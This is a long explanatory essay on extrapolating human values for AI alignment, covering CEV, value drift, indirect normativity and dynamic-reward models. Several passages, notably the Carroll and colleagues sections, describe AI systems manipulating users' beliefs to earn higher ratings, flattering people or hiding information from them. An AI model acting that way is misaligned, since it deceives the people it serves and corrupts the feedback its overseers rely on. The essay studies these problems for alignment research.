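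Armstrong expects people to rebel when a machine tells them what their true preferences are, so he considers letting the AI gently influence them to accept the values it has synthesised, if its designers are confident that the result is safe. A commenter suggested letting people change those values instead, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. The commenter's suggestion is better, because people's approval would mean little if the AI had influenced them to give it.

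### Whether one person's preferences contain enough information

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer could not recover a person's values from her behaviour, even if she had a complete and precise set of them. A more radical possibility is that no such set exists. Vinding argues in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that nobody could give a machine even one person's preferences in a way that would make it reliably act as that person would have wanted.

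Vinding argues that a person can have only coarse preferences about the world, because it contains far more morally relevant detail than any brain can represent. The number of possible futures is much larger still, and many will contain dilemmas that nobody has yet imagined. He compares predicting someone's verdict on these dilemmas to predicting, from her present brain state, which dishes she will like in twenty years if those dishes contain ingredients that don't exist yet. He also asks what our ancestors of ten million years ago would have wanted us to do about colonising space.

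The argument from storage is weaker than it looks, because a short rule can answer an unlimited number of questions. People can multiply numbers without having memorised every product. Similarly, a person whose only value was to minimise suffering could have a preference about every possible future without having imagined any of them. An AI could supply the facts about each future and apply that person's rule. Vinding therefore needs to show that people don't have rules that settle these cases, because a limit on how much information a brain can hold doesn't establish this.

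Vinding's better evidence is how easily people's values change. He switched from classical utilitarianism, which counts both happiness and suffering, to negative utilitarianism, which prioritises reducing suffering, after encountering a modest number of new arguments. Either theory could rank many futures, but his earlier preferences may not have determined which one he would adopt. He says that calling such a change "idealisation" is like calling human DNA an idealisation of the ancestral DNA it evolved from. But people, unlike DNA, have opinions about how they want to change. Those opinions rule out some changes, such as brainwashing, but they are often too vague to choose between two honest ways of reflecting.

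Vinding's conclusion is too strong if it means that an AI can't act on a person's preferences at all. The exerciser's present preferences may not determine what she should think about alien forms of consciousness, but they probably do rule out breaking her leg to keep her from exercising. Vinding accepts that people can still build coarse rules into machines and institutions, and reach compromises with one another about them. His argument is stronger against the hope that one person's preferences contain a precise answer to every future question, which a sufficiently intelligent AI would only have to find.

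## Proposals for getting a usable answer from several endpoints

An AI that acts for a woman must still act when her preferences leave many future questions open. Some proposals use whatever her possible endpoints have in common. Others let her present self decide which results count, let simulated people choose, or allow the AI to use any endpoint a sensible procedure could have reached.

### Acting only where endpoints agree

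CEV already contains a version of the first idea. Yudkowsky describes three quantities the AI should estimate before acting on an extrapolated wish, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

- Spread is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person wants. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum events, unknown facts or a calculation too long for anyone to carry out.
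- Muddle is self-contradiction. A man is muddled about bananas if he would not want one after getting it, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get it.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person. She would readily agree to a short-distance wish once she heard the explanation. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible.

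These quantities roughly match the three failures that people often confuse. Path dependence appears as spread, because the same woman could come to want different things. Muddle covers people like Cheragh, who will regret her choice whether or not she writes the novel. Endpoints that the starting person rejects are often distant from her, but this match is loose, since she can fully understand a result and still reject it.

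Spread, muddle and distance all reduce the weight of an extrapolated wish. They weaken a "yes" faster than a "no", as in the cheesecake example, and the AI needs more agreement to steer people into a narrow range of futures than to keep them out of one. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

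Yudkowsky wrote these rules mainly for agreement between people, but a designer could apply them to one person's endpoints. One forum participant suggests that a person's CEV should include only what she would want under almost any reasonable extrapolation. He expects his own CEV to include an end to involuntary human death, and to be less definite about animals the simpler they are.

Suppose a woman leaves a valley to an AI trustee, with instructions to do what she would want on reflection. The valley can become a park (Q), housing (R), a golf course (S) or a waste dump (P). Her reflection could reach any of three endpoints, where she would rank the plans Q>R>S>P, R>Q>S>P and Q>S>R>P respectively.

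| Comparison | First endpoint | Second endpoint | Third endpoint | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park or golf course | park | park | park | yes |
| Park or housing | park | housing | park | no |
| Housing or golf course | housing | housing | golf course | no |
| Dump or any other plan | other plan | other plan | other plan | yes |

The AI can rule out the dump, and the golf course as long as the park is possible, but it can't rank the park against housing. Two of the three endpoints favour the park, but that majority means little without a reason to weight the endpoints equally. If the designer simulated a hundred courses of reflection and eighty reached the second endpoint, counting courses would favour housing. A different sample might favour the park.

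The order of events can also matter. Suppose the valley will become a dump unless the AI intervenes, and the AI changes the plan only when every endpoint prefers the new one. If permission for housing arrives first, the AI switches to housing and then keeps it, because the endpoints disagree about whether the park would be better. If permission for the golf course arrives first, the AI switches to the golf course and later to the park. So the planning office's timetable determines what happens to the valley, much as the order of the arguments determined the woman's values in the equality example. The rule does guarantee that the valley won't stay a golf course once the park is available.

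### When agreement is thin

Suppose a fourth course of reflection ends with the ranking P>S>R>Q. This reverses every comparison on which the other three agreed, so the AI can no longer rank any of the options. As with Bernheim and Rangel's similar rule for choices, more evidence can remove agreement but never add it. The designer could dismiss the fourth endpoint as the product of bad reflection, but she would then need a standard for good reflection. She could instead accept 95% agreement if she had a way to count endpoints.

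An AI that stops whenever agreement runs out also makes a choice, since in the valley doing nothing means a dump. Stopping is safest when the situation will not get worse while the AI waits. Yudkowsky expects people's extrapolated wishes to converge most where the need is most obvious, so he hopes for enough agreement to give humanity "emergency first aid". The AI might not need precise predictions, and 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition could be enough. But he accepts that too much spread would rule out CEV even for first aid, because it would be impossible to say what humanity wanted.

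If the woman's endpoints agree only that the dump is worst, the AI should probably choose the plan that is easiest to reverse. It could open a park now and build houses later, but it could hardly demolish a town to make a park. This choice isn't neutral, because by the second endpoint's values every year of the park is a year without homes, but that loss is smaller than the loss from a permanent mistake.

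Acting on agreement answers much of the complaint about routes, since it doesn't need a single endpoint, but it does less to answer the complaint about authority. All of a person's endpoints might agree on something she now abhors, and all of humanity's might agree to something terrible for those left out. Yudkowsky imagines that the AI extrapolates everyone and 80% turn out to be selfish. They might vote to let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. He calls such an outcome "a real possibility" but declines to add a rule against it, arguing that programmers who adjusted CEV until they liked the result might as well abandon it. His position is consistent, but few people would accept agreement as their only standard after hearing the example.

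While finishing the essay, Yudkowsky also came to worry that the rules would make a bad first procedure too hard to replace. If people must compromise over everything, they must also compromise over whether to drop that requirement. Requiring broad agreement restrains a reckless AI, but it also makes its programmers' initial mistakes harder to correct. He therefore demoted the rules to optional features, which the first procedure should include only if they don't get in the way of improving it.

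### Fixing the standard at one moment

A designer could instead tie the standard to the person's mind at a particular time. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a theory of this kind, in which someone who asks what is right is asking what she would conclude if she applied her current way of deciding with more knowledge, more arguments and better self-understanding.

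Arbital compares this to counting apples. A person could miscount six apples on a table, or take a pill that makes her see seven, but there would still be six. Similarly, a pill that made her want to kill people would not make killing right. Her new self would want something other than what is right. Rightness is therefore a "logical constant", fixed for each person at each moment, although nobody can calculate it exactly. But if a trustworthy AI told her that she would not want to eat cows after thinking about it for a while, that would be evidence about whether eating them is right.

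This would not lock in her present opinions, because the extrapolation includes arguments that might change her mind. It uses her own standards to separate valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacked her brain. An ancient Greek who admired glorious deaths in battle might therefore have a constant under which such deaths are wrong.

The theory's great strength is that an AI can't make its task easier by changing the person. If it persuaded her to love paperclips, its goal would still come from the mind she had before. The theory also relies heavily on her own standards to identify errors, which partly answers the complaint about authority.

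This doesn't answer the objection that the endpoint depends on the route. People get the same number of apples whether they count from the left or the right, but where the woman in the equality example ended up depended on the order of the arguments. Her initial mind, even specified in perfect detail, determines a single result only if something in it also determines that order, and nothing in it did.

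It is also unclear why one moment should have this authority. A person asking what is right can only mean by the word what she means now, but a designer can choose from many moments. The exerciser may have one constant on Sunday and another on Monday. The man who has already taken the murder pill could say that his earlier self was the one who wanted something other than what is right. A designer who sides with the earlier man has to appeal to how the change happened. That appeal is convincing for a drug, but much less so for parenthood or a loss of faith.

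The best reason for choosing a moment before the AI starts work is practical, because the AI will not yet have had a chance to influence anyone. But the exact date could still decide the outcome. If a conversation on Tuesday raised the woman's weight on equality from 0.5 to 0.7, she would end near 1 in either order, whereas on Monday the order could have changed where she ended. Fixing the date also gives one self the kind of permanent control over later selves that Pitis called a dictatorship of the first period.

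### Approving each step

A natural way to protect the present self is to ask for approval as the extrapolation proceeds. Armstrong shows how this could go wrong in "Mahatma Armstrong", a story in which he imagines extrapolating himself.

The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic. The second makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals. The third can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he decides to care equally about all sentient creatures. The fourth finds the boundary of sentience arbitrary and extends his concern to all living things. The fifth finds the boundary of life arbitrary too, because of viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth thinks there may be beauty in everything, so he makes himself value everything. The seventh is distressed that animals eat one another and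 destroy valuable rocks, and concludes that he should try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong says only that this is possible, and that he would want his initial values to prevail in any large conflict. He anticipates the objection that the seventh Armstrong's values are the ones he would reach by following the path he wants to follow, and answers that he must change the path now that he knows where it leads. He doesn't favour the seventh set of values for having developed from his own, since he is fairly sure that torture could make him accept any values.

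Each Armstrong approves of the next change, but the first rejects the final result. As in the self-torturer's case, approval of each step doesn't imply approval of the whole sequence. If each version kept 90% of what the previous one valued and never regained anything, the seventh would have only 53% of the original values.

Several commenters on the story think a careful reasoner would have stopped early. Sentience has no sharp boundary, but that doesn't make everything equally sentient, just as the lack of a sharp line between short and tall doesn't make everyone the same height. The fifth Armstrong's decision to "value all worthwhile things" is circular because it doesn't say which things are worthwhile. Another commenter notes that "more altruism" could mean caring more about the same people or caring about more kinds of thing, and that the story shifts from one meaning to the other.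 These are good criticisms of the example, and they make this particular ending less likely. But Armstrong's argument requires only that some sequence of attractive steps ends badly, and better reasoning might not rule out every such sequence.

It is hard to write a general rule that forbids the bad steps in the sequence. One commenter imagines showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of how not to extrapolate. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person isn't intelligent enough to say, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees and asks for a general rule that identifies safe upgrades.

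Another commenter thought CEV already required the first Armstrong to approve the second. The second would argue his case, and the extrapolation would continue only if the first accepted it. The first would also remain available for comparison. This is an improvement if the first Armstrong reviews every later version too. But later versions may be so distant from him that he can't follow their arguments, and he would then have to reject them out of ignorance or accept them on trust.

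### Vetoing the result

One commenter proposes that the AI treat each change to a person's values as an action whose consequences include all the further changes it would lead to. The AI would make the change only if the person found the whole sequence acceptable now. The first Armstrong could then refuse the first step because it eventually led to the destruction of all life.

The commenter immediately notes a drawback, which is that a committed racist would never approve a sequence that ended with him no longer being racist, however much he learned on the way. Another reader makes the same point with the example of an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasons would imply giving rights to women. His reasoning has the same form as Armstrong's, in that he looks ahead, dislikes where the principle leads, and changes direction at the start.

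Someone who thinks Armstrong is right to refuse and the racist is wrong to is judging the endpoints by her own values, as observers of Fred and Huck probably do. Checking the quality of the reasoning would settle many cases, since the racist probably holds false beliefs and the seventh Armstrong has argued badly. It wouldn't help with a future Armstrong whose arguments contained no mistakes.

Another proposal is to simulate an argument between the first self and the last, and to accept the last self's values only if the first is convinced. But a far more intelligent debater might win through hypnosis or manipulation, and might even consider this ethical because it was efficient. The proposer would forbid deception and any method that either side would consider unfair if it knew all the facts. A critic replied that selecting the morally relevant facts is a large part of the original problem.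 Restricting the debaters to text would limit some kinds of manipulation, though nobody in the discussion could say whether it would eliminate them.

Yudkowsky considers a simpler veto, in which the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He doubts that even a good judge would always answer correctly. In his example, the extrapolated majority decides to let infants develop in whatever way infant psychology favours, instead of growing into ordinary humans. The judge sees weeping parents and reads wise philosophical justifications. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

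The veto gives the present person real authority, and it can stop disasters she can recognise. But it is less effective against subtle mistakes, and it can't choose between two endpoints she finds equally acceptable. It can also harm other people, since a racist who refuses to change will go on harming the victims of his racism. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities, because this would be much better than locking in current values. The proposal applies only to AIs that are already aligned, coherent and well tested. Those conditions are sensible, but testing such an AI means deciding which of its changes of mind are improvements, so the testers face the Last Judge's problem.

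One compromise in the same discussion is to cap the number of steps between a person and her extrapolated self at two or three. With a loss of 10% per step, three steps would preserve 73% of the original values. She could raise or lower the cap later if the extrapolated self approved. The cap allows some growth and limits how far a mistake can take her from her original values. But a step has no standard unit, so "become wiser" could be one step or a thousand.

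### Handing the question to simulated people

A designer who can't say how a person should reflect could ask her to work it out under better conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying an AI's goal by describing a process that would find it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a version in which the utility of a possible world is how good the person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI tries to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

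Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a process precise. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the design, someone makes a mathematical model of a single human brain, then specifies an environment in which that brain will spend centuries thinking about the nature of the good. The AI's utility function, U, is whatever function the brain comes up with. Like "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2^100", this definition is exact, but its result would be very hard to calculate, so the AI would have to estimate U by reasoning about what the brain would probably conclude.

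Christiano thought the design was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The design responds to the complaint about authority by letting the simulated person decide which of her impulses are errors. She has centuries to investigate, and she can change her methods if they seem to be failing. The design also produces one answer, because the model and the environment determine everything in the simulation. But the answer is unique only because the designer has specified one model and one environment. A different brain, or the same brain with different books, might produce a different U, whereas the question about primes has the same answer however it is worded. If the woman from the equality example used a library that listed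 argument A before argument B, U would give almost all its weight to equality, and the designer who stocked the library would have influenced the result without intending to.

Because the AI can't run the simulation, it may not know which endpoint the brain would reach. It could average over the possibilities. Suppose the three endpoints for the valley are equally likely, and each endpoint's top-ranked plan scores 3 points and the others score 2, 1 and 0. The park averages about 2.7 and housing averages 2, so the AI creates the park. Averaging settles a comparison that the agreement rule left open. But if housing scored 10 instead of 3 at the second endpoint, it would average about 4.3 and the AI would build houses. The decision depends on how the AI compares strengths of preference between endpoints, which is the problem Pettigrew faced with Fernando's earlier and later selves.

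Critics also worry that during the centuries of reflection, the simulated people would adopt bad values under social pressure or become twisted in ways that nobody can yet predict. A defender replies that the simulated people could anticipate these dangers, isolate parts of the process and examine them from outside. One critic answers that they might recognise a problem only after altering themselves. He also points out that outsiders have thought of difficulties that a particular group of simulated people might miss. Including a much wider range of people would help, but would also increase the risk of harmful group dynamics.

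Designers therefore have good reason to set some safeguards in advance, such as rules on how the simulated people may alter themselves, even though each safeguard also restricts what those people can conclude.

### Many acceptable answers

Some defenders of CEV think it is a mistake to search for one correct endpoint. Replying to Marcello's objection that reflection may not be coherent, one of them imagines a thousand copies of Paul Christiano who live together in comfort, never die, and discuss what the AI should do. The AI carries out any feasible plan that a large supermajority of them supports. The defender agrees that slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to very different plans, but he would still consider it a pretty good outcome if one such procedure were picked at random and run honestly to decide the future.

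A designer can admit that reflection has several acceptable results and still reject others, such as a universe of paperclips. Similarly, a town that needs a doctor might have five competent applicants and no good way to rank them. It could reasonably draw lots among the five, but that would not justify including an applicant who had never studied medicine.

The argument depends on how highly each endpoint rates the others' ideal futures. Suppose a woman has five equally likely endpoints, and each rates its own ideal future at 100%. If each rates the others' ideal futures at 90%, a random draw has an expected value of 92% by any endpoint's standards. If each rates them at only 2%, the expected value falls to about 22%. A compromise that every endpoint rated at 60% would be worse than the draw in the first case and far better in the second. The defender's optimism is therefore justified only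 in something like the first case. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as possible, the second seems more likely.

If one procedure in a hundred ended like the seventh Armstrong, a random draw would carry a 1% chance of destroying all life, however good the other ninety-nine results were. The designer could lower this risk by letting the present person veto outcomes they find appalling. The veto would block some real moral progress, but it would have to block a great deal to be worse than the risk.

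### Stopping after moderate extrapolation

Another defender of CEV suggests limiting how far the AI extrapolates. He guesses that the direction of extrapolation is fairly stable for moderate improvements, such as making a person twice as intelligent and giving them ten times as much information and time to think. With unlimited resources, there may be no single result. He compares the situation to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows in its floor. Walkers who enter from different sides all head downhill to roughly the same area, even if they would end up in different hollows. On this view, CEV indicates a direction, and the AI should follow it only while it still gives a sensible answer.

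This proposal is attractive because much of the benefit of reflection probably comes early. A person who corrects her factual mistakes and thinks about a decision for a year will avoid many things she would regret. Stopping early also keeps the result close enough for her to understand, which helps with the complaint about authority. However, nobody has tested whether reflection works this way. In the equality example, stopping early would bring the two results closer together, but they would still recommend different policies because the two courses separate at the first argument.

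The same defender proposes using evolutionary fitness to break ties when human values conflict, but not to the point of causing rapid population growth. Fitness is at least well defined, but many people would reject it as a standard. A couple who use contraception, for example, have no reason of their own to let it decide between two things they care about.

### Who chooses the acceptable procedures

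Someone also has to decide which procedures belong in the lottery, or how much extrapolation is moderate. The complaint about authority applies again if the designer decides, while the present person might include only procedures that support her current opinions.

Yudkowsky approaches this kind of problem by looking for advice that opponents could accept from each other. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear making a mistake. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would ignore the advice. They need advice that would correct deep errors no matter who was making them. Yudkowsky thinks they would therefore tell him to extrapolate his values along with everyone else's, and that they should then do the same themselves.

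This test excludes procedures that fix the winner in advance, but people can still disagree about the details. Yudkowsky's programmers would want to extrapolate as far as medium distance, even against muddled opposition from people's present selves, because they expect everyone to end up accepting Islam. Their opponent might accept the same distance because he expects everyone to end up an atheist. They can agree as long as neither knows who is right, but an AI's prediction of the results would give one side a reason to withdraw, so they would have to agree on the procedures before seeing any forecasts.

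Programmers who can look at the results and try again face a similar temptation to keep searching for a future they personally like. Yudkowsky would let them abandon a procedure whose outcome they couldn't accept, but would limit them to about three attempts in total. Choosing one result from three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Choosing from sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far. The limit does not account for the influence they had in deciding which procedures to try.

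## Alignment without a single idealised value set

Rules for choosing among endpoints still assume that an AI should serve a person's reflective conclusions. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers accept that there may be no single set of conclusions to serve. They try to base alignment instead on the person's own choices, the options open to her, the norms of a job, or limits on how an AI may change her.

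### Values that people partly make

Carlsmith's doubts about idealisation lead him to a view he compares to existentialism. He still thinks that a person can be wrong about how to get something she already values, and that she can decide how much authority to give to an imagined adviser or a process of reflection. Beyond that, he thinks she has to create some of her values by choosing them.

He argues that someone who only tries to discover what her ideal self would do may never get an answer. Suppose that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she then gets full information. What she should do is now whatever a person in her position would do. But she is that person and hasn't decided yet, so at some point she has to decide without copying anybody.

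Carlsmith imagines being advised by a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns probably aren't conscious, and the adviser can explain their appeal only by mentioning abstract jazz. The adviser warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. If the adviser's values define what is good for Carlsmith, Carlsmith is wrong to prefer the puppies. On the view Carlsmith favours, he can listen to the adviser, trust him less as he becomes harder to understand, and still choose the puppies.

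One commenter on his essay concludes that people with no firm views about what matters have little to lose by deferring to a long process of reflection. People with settled convictions who reflect further in the hope that all routes converge could lose something they care about, in exchange for a result that partly depends on how somebody arranged the process.

This view answers much of the complaint about routes, because a person can act even if her endpoints disagree, and it leaves the authority with her. But it is advice for the person who is choosing, and an AI can't make Huck's choice for him. If the AI waits for Huck to decide, it still influences him through what it tells him and when. It is also unclear how Carlsmith could object to a choice that follows skilful persuasion, since a convert can commit to new values as wholeheartedly as anyone. Carlsmith expects that such choices can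 be more than arbitrary picks, but admits he has no worked-out account of how.

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that nobody has a set of True Values inside them that an observer could simply read. Anyone who infers a person's values has already made choices, such as which atoms count as part of her and what to do when she says different things at different times. Engineers often worry about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy for a goal to become unreliable when someone optimises it hard. They picture a proxy U drifting away from a true goal V. Steiner thinks this picture is misleading for human values because there is no V to compare with U.

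A reader who endorses Steiner's account suggests treating the study of values like any soft science, by building models, testing them and relying on them only within the range that experiments support. An AI could then act where all the reasonable models of a person agree, and be cautious where they disagree. This is a sensible way to work without a true V, but somebody has to decide which models are reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody can decide this from behaviour alone.

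### Options instead of preferences

Sugden's opportunity criterion counts a change as an improvement for a person if she can still choose everything she could choose before, and something else as well. It doesn't matter which option she would pick, or whether she would pick the same one tomorrow. Sugden has in mind someone who regards all her actions as her own, including future ones that she can't predict and might not now want. If the exerciser thinks of herself this way, she wants both the gym and the sofa to be available, and doesn't have to decide whether her Sunday or Monday preferences are her real ones.

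The criterion works well as a restraint on an AI, which would need a strong reason to take options away. It is less useful for large decisions, which usually open some options and close others. For example, if a woman leaves a valley to an AI trustee, the AI might have to choose between a park and a housing estate. Each would offer opportunities that the other wouldn't, so the AI would need to know which opportunities matter to her to rank them.

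Persuasion is a harder problem because it can leave every option in place. An AI could feed a man conspiracy theories until he wanted nothing else, even though he could still read all the same newspapers. A defender could reply that independence of mind is itself an opportunity, but would then have to say which influences reduce it.

### How an AI can choose its own judge

The conspiracy theory example comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which examines what an AI should maximise when its actions change the person who judges them. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set of "cognitive states", written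 θ, which cover anything in a person's mind that affects how she rates an action. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state or stays in it. The two Bobs rate the AI's actions as follows:

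| Who is judging | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob also applies his ratings to the other's situation. Natural Bob would not want to see the material even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and the conspiracy theorist would want to see it even if he recovered. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

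Suppose the AI tries to maximise the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 100 and showing him conspiracy theories earns 800. Nobody has told the AI to manipulate Bob, but it accepts one terrible rating because the conspiracy theories make him easier to please at every later step.

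Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two cognitive states who can't return to the first after leaving it. If her long-run average rating can be higher by some margin after the switch than it could ever be without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period causes the switch.

This makes path dependence more dangerous. The order of the two arguments in the equality example might have been an accident, but an AI that maximises a woman's ratings has a reason to choose it. If she would be easier to satisfy as an egalitarian, the AI will present argument A first, and she will sincerely approve of the result.

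Making the AI more short-sighted helps only in some cases. An AI that plans one step ahead can't carry out a plan to persuade someone gradually, and it has less time to benefit from persuading them quickly. But it also ignores any harm that comes later. Clickbait gets readers' attention today and makes them distrust the service later, so a short-sighted recommender will serve it even when a far-sighted one may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

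### Eight definitions of optimal behaviour

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to whose ratings should count. The table shows what each answer recommends for Bob and for Derek. Bob starts in his natural state, and his case runs for at least three steps. Derek, whom they adapt from Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it.

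| Definition | Ratings that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those he gives at each moment | convert him | do nothing |
| Final reward | those of his final self, applied to every step | convert him | push him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | those of his first self, applied to every step | do nothing | push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | those he would have given at each moment without the AI | do nothing | push him into poetry |
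| Constrained real-time reward | those he gives at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his mind develops | do nothing | do nothing |
| Myopic reward | those he gives now, for the next step only | do nothing | push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | those of one cognitive state that the designer considers correct | depends on the state | depends on the state |
| ParetoUD | those of every cognitive state he could reach | do nothing | do nothing |

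Final reward gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate. Even over a single step, it favours converting Bob, because converted Bob rates the action at 100 and natural Bob would rate inaction at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people read the responses and then say which they prefer. A chatbot trained like this can do well by flattering people or hiding information from them.

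Initial reward is unsafe, even though an AI that ignores a person's later preferences has no direct reason to change them. For example, Derek's first self wants him to be a poet, and he can't be one without turning into somebody who hates it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when an AI optimising initial reward arrives, it will also try to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Pitis saw the same danger in letting preferences from the first period govern all later periods.

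They class CEV as a privileged reward. They see nothing wrong with this definition if the designer picks a good reward function, but they doubt that a designer could obtain the one an idealised person would have. Under this definition, an AI can also push Derek into poetry if the designer decides that his ambition is what counts.

Under ParetoUD, their own proposal, a policy passes if, by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach, its expected total is at least as high as that of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one cognitive state without becoming worse for another. Converting Bob would change the three-step total from 30 to −300 by natural Bob's ratings, so the rule forbids it. Each of the other seven definitions can select a policy that at least one of the person's possible selves considers worse than having no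 AI.

The drawback of these objectives is passivity. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD both recommend inaction for Bob and Derek, which seems right, but they also recommend it in many cases where a person could use some help. Natural shifts reward also forgoes improving people beyond what would have happened anyway. Under ParetoUD, one unusual cognitive state is enough to block a policy that all the others favour, just as a fourth endpoint removed all agreement about the valley.

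Requiring unanimity can also permit an unpleasant outcome. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. His AI can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and therefore drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this, since every possible Charlie rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. But Charlie now worries more, still misses his target, and rates his situation at −5 instead of −1. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether the AI has behaved well. Part of the difficulty is that each reward function scores what happens but not the change from one state of mind to another, so the original Charlie can't object to being frightened. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding meta-preferences to the model.

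### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she would hate now but be glad of once she had more energy. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same numbers as Bob, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. A rule that uses only those numbers must treat the two alike, yet many people who would protect Bob would want the AI to nudge Diana. Under real-time reward, the AI converts Bob and gets Diana to work out, while under ParetoUD it does neither.

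The model leaves out facts that could separate the two cases. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, and Diana may have wanted to be fitter for years. Carroll and colleagues accept that their example depends on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could record every relevant fact for something as open-ended as a social media feed. Even with more facts, a designer who penalises false beliefs but not pressure has already decided which kinds of influence are legitimate.

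A defender of real-time reward might say that the numbers are wrong, because if conversion were so bad for Bob, natural Bob should rate it far below −100, low enough to outweigh any later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to cancel the change, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on. The dispute is about how to compare ratings between selves, the same question that decided whether Pettigrew's Fernando should sign away part of his pension.

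Another of their results shows that once a designer has decided how to score complete histories, an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward can represent the problem. The state only has to record everything that has happened so far, and the AI receives the score at the end. Any problem with changing rewards can therefore become one with a fixed goal, but only after somebody has chosen a standpoint by deciding whose ratings count.

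It isn't always obvious what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, so in their clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the equivalent of inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

### Norms for a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI should not be aligned with people's preferences, because preferences change and conflict. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and their values sometimes change without their becoming better informed. When that happens, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are more rational. The paper instead proposes aligning each system with norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on.

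They think developers already do this in part. When people rate a chatbot's answers for training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than whether they personally want it. A general-purpose system would be aligned to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When Kay can't rank the beach holiday against the painting course, it gives her information and leaves the decision to her. It understands that her values may take priority over her immediate requests, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to help her harm others.

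Tan and colleagues also suggest a way to remove one motive for manipulation. An AI that maximises its total reward for following instructions has a reason to talk its user into giving easier ones. They propose that the AI should rank outcomes only within a given sequence of instructions, and have no preference between histories in which the user gives different instructions. It would still try to do each task well, but would gain nothing by steering the user towards easy tasks. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems. An AI with no preference about what Bob becomes would also have no reason to avoid accidentally converting him.

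Norms can conflict just as preferences do. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant should respect both the values behind her first instruction, which are a reason to refuse, and her present autonomy, which is a reason to order the food. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't determine which should take priority.

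A defender can answer that human assistants cope with such cases all the time. People might agree that an assistant should remind Alice of her earlier request once and then do as she asks, or that she can set a waiting period in advance. They could accept such a rule without agreeing which Alice is the real one. This is a good answer, and probably the main advantage of norms over idealised values. Someone must still choose between Alice's standpoints, but the people who will live with the rule make that choice together and can change it later.

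The answer depends on who takes part in the agreement. Under norms negotiated by Huck's white neighbours, an assistant would have had to report Jim. Tan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to agree, and they favour methods that sometimes let the people who would suffer most overrule a majority. Jim could then reject the norm, and the assistant would protect him whatever Huck thought was right, which is a better result than Huck's stated values would produce. This works only if the designers count Jim as a stakeholder. That is a moral judgement, but they can state it openly and defend it.

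### Governing how preferences form

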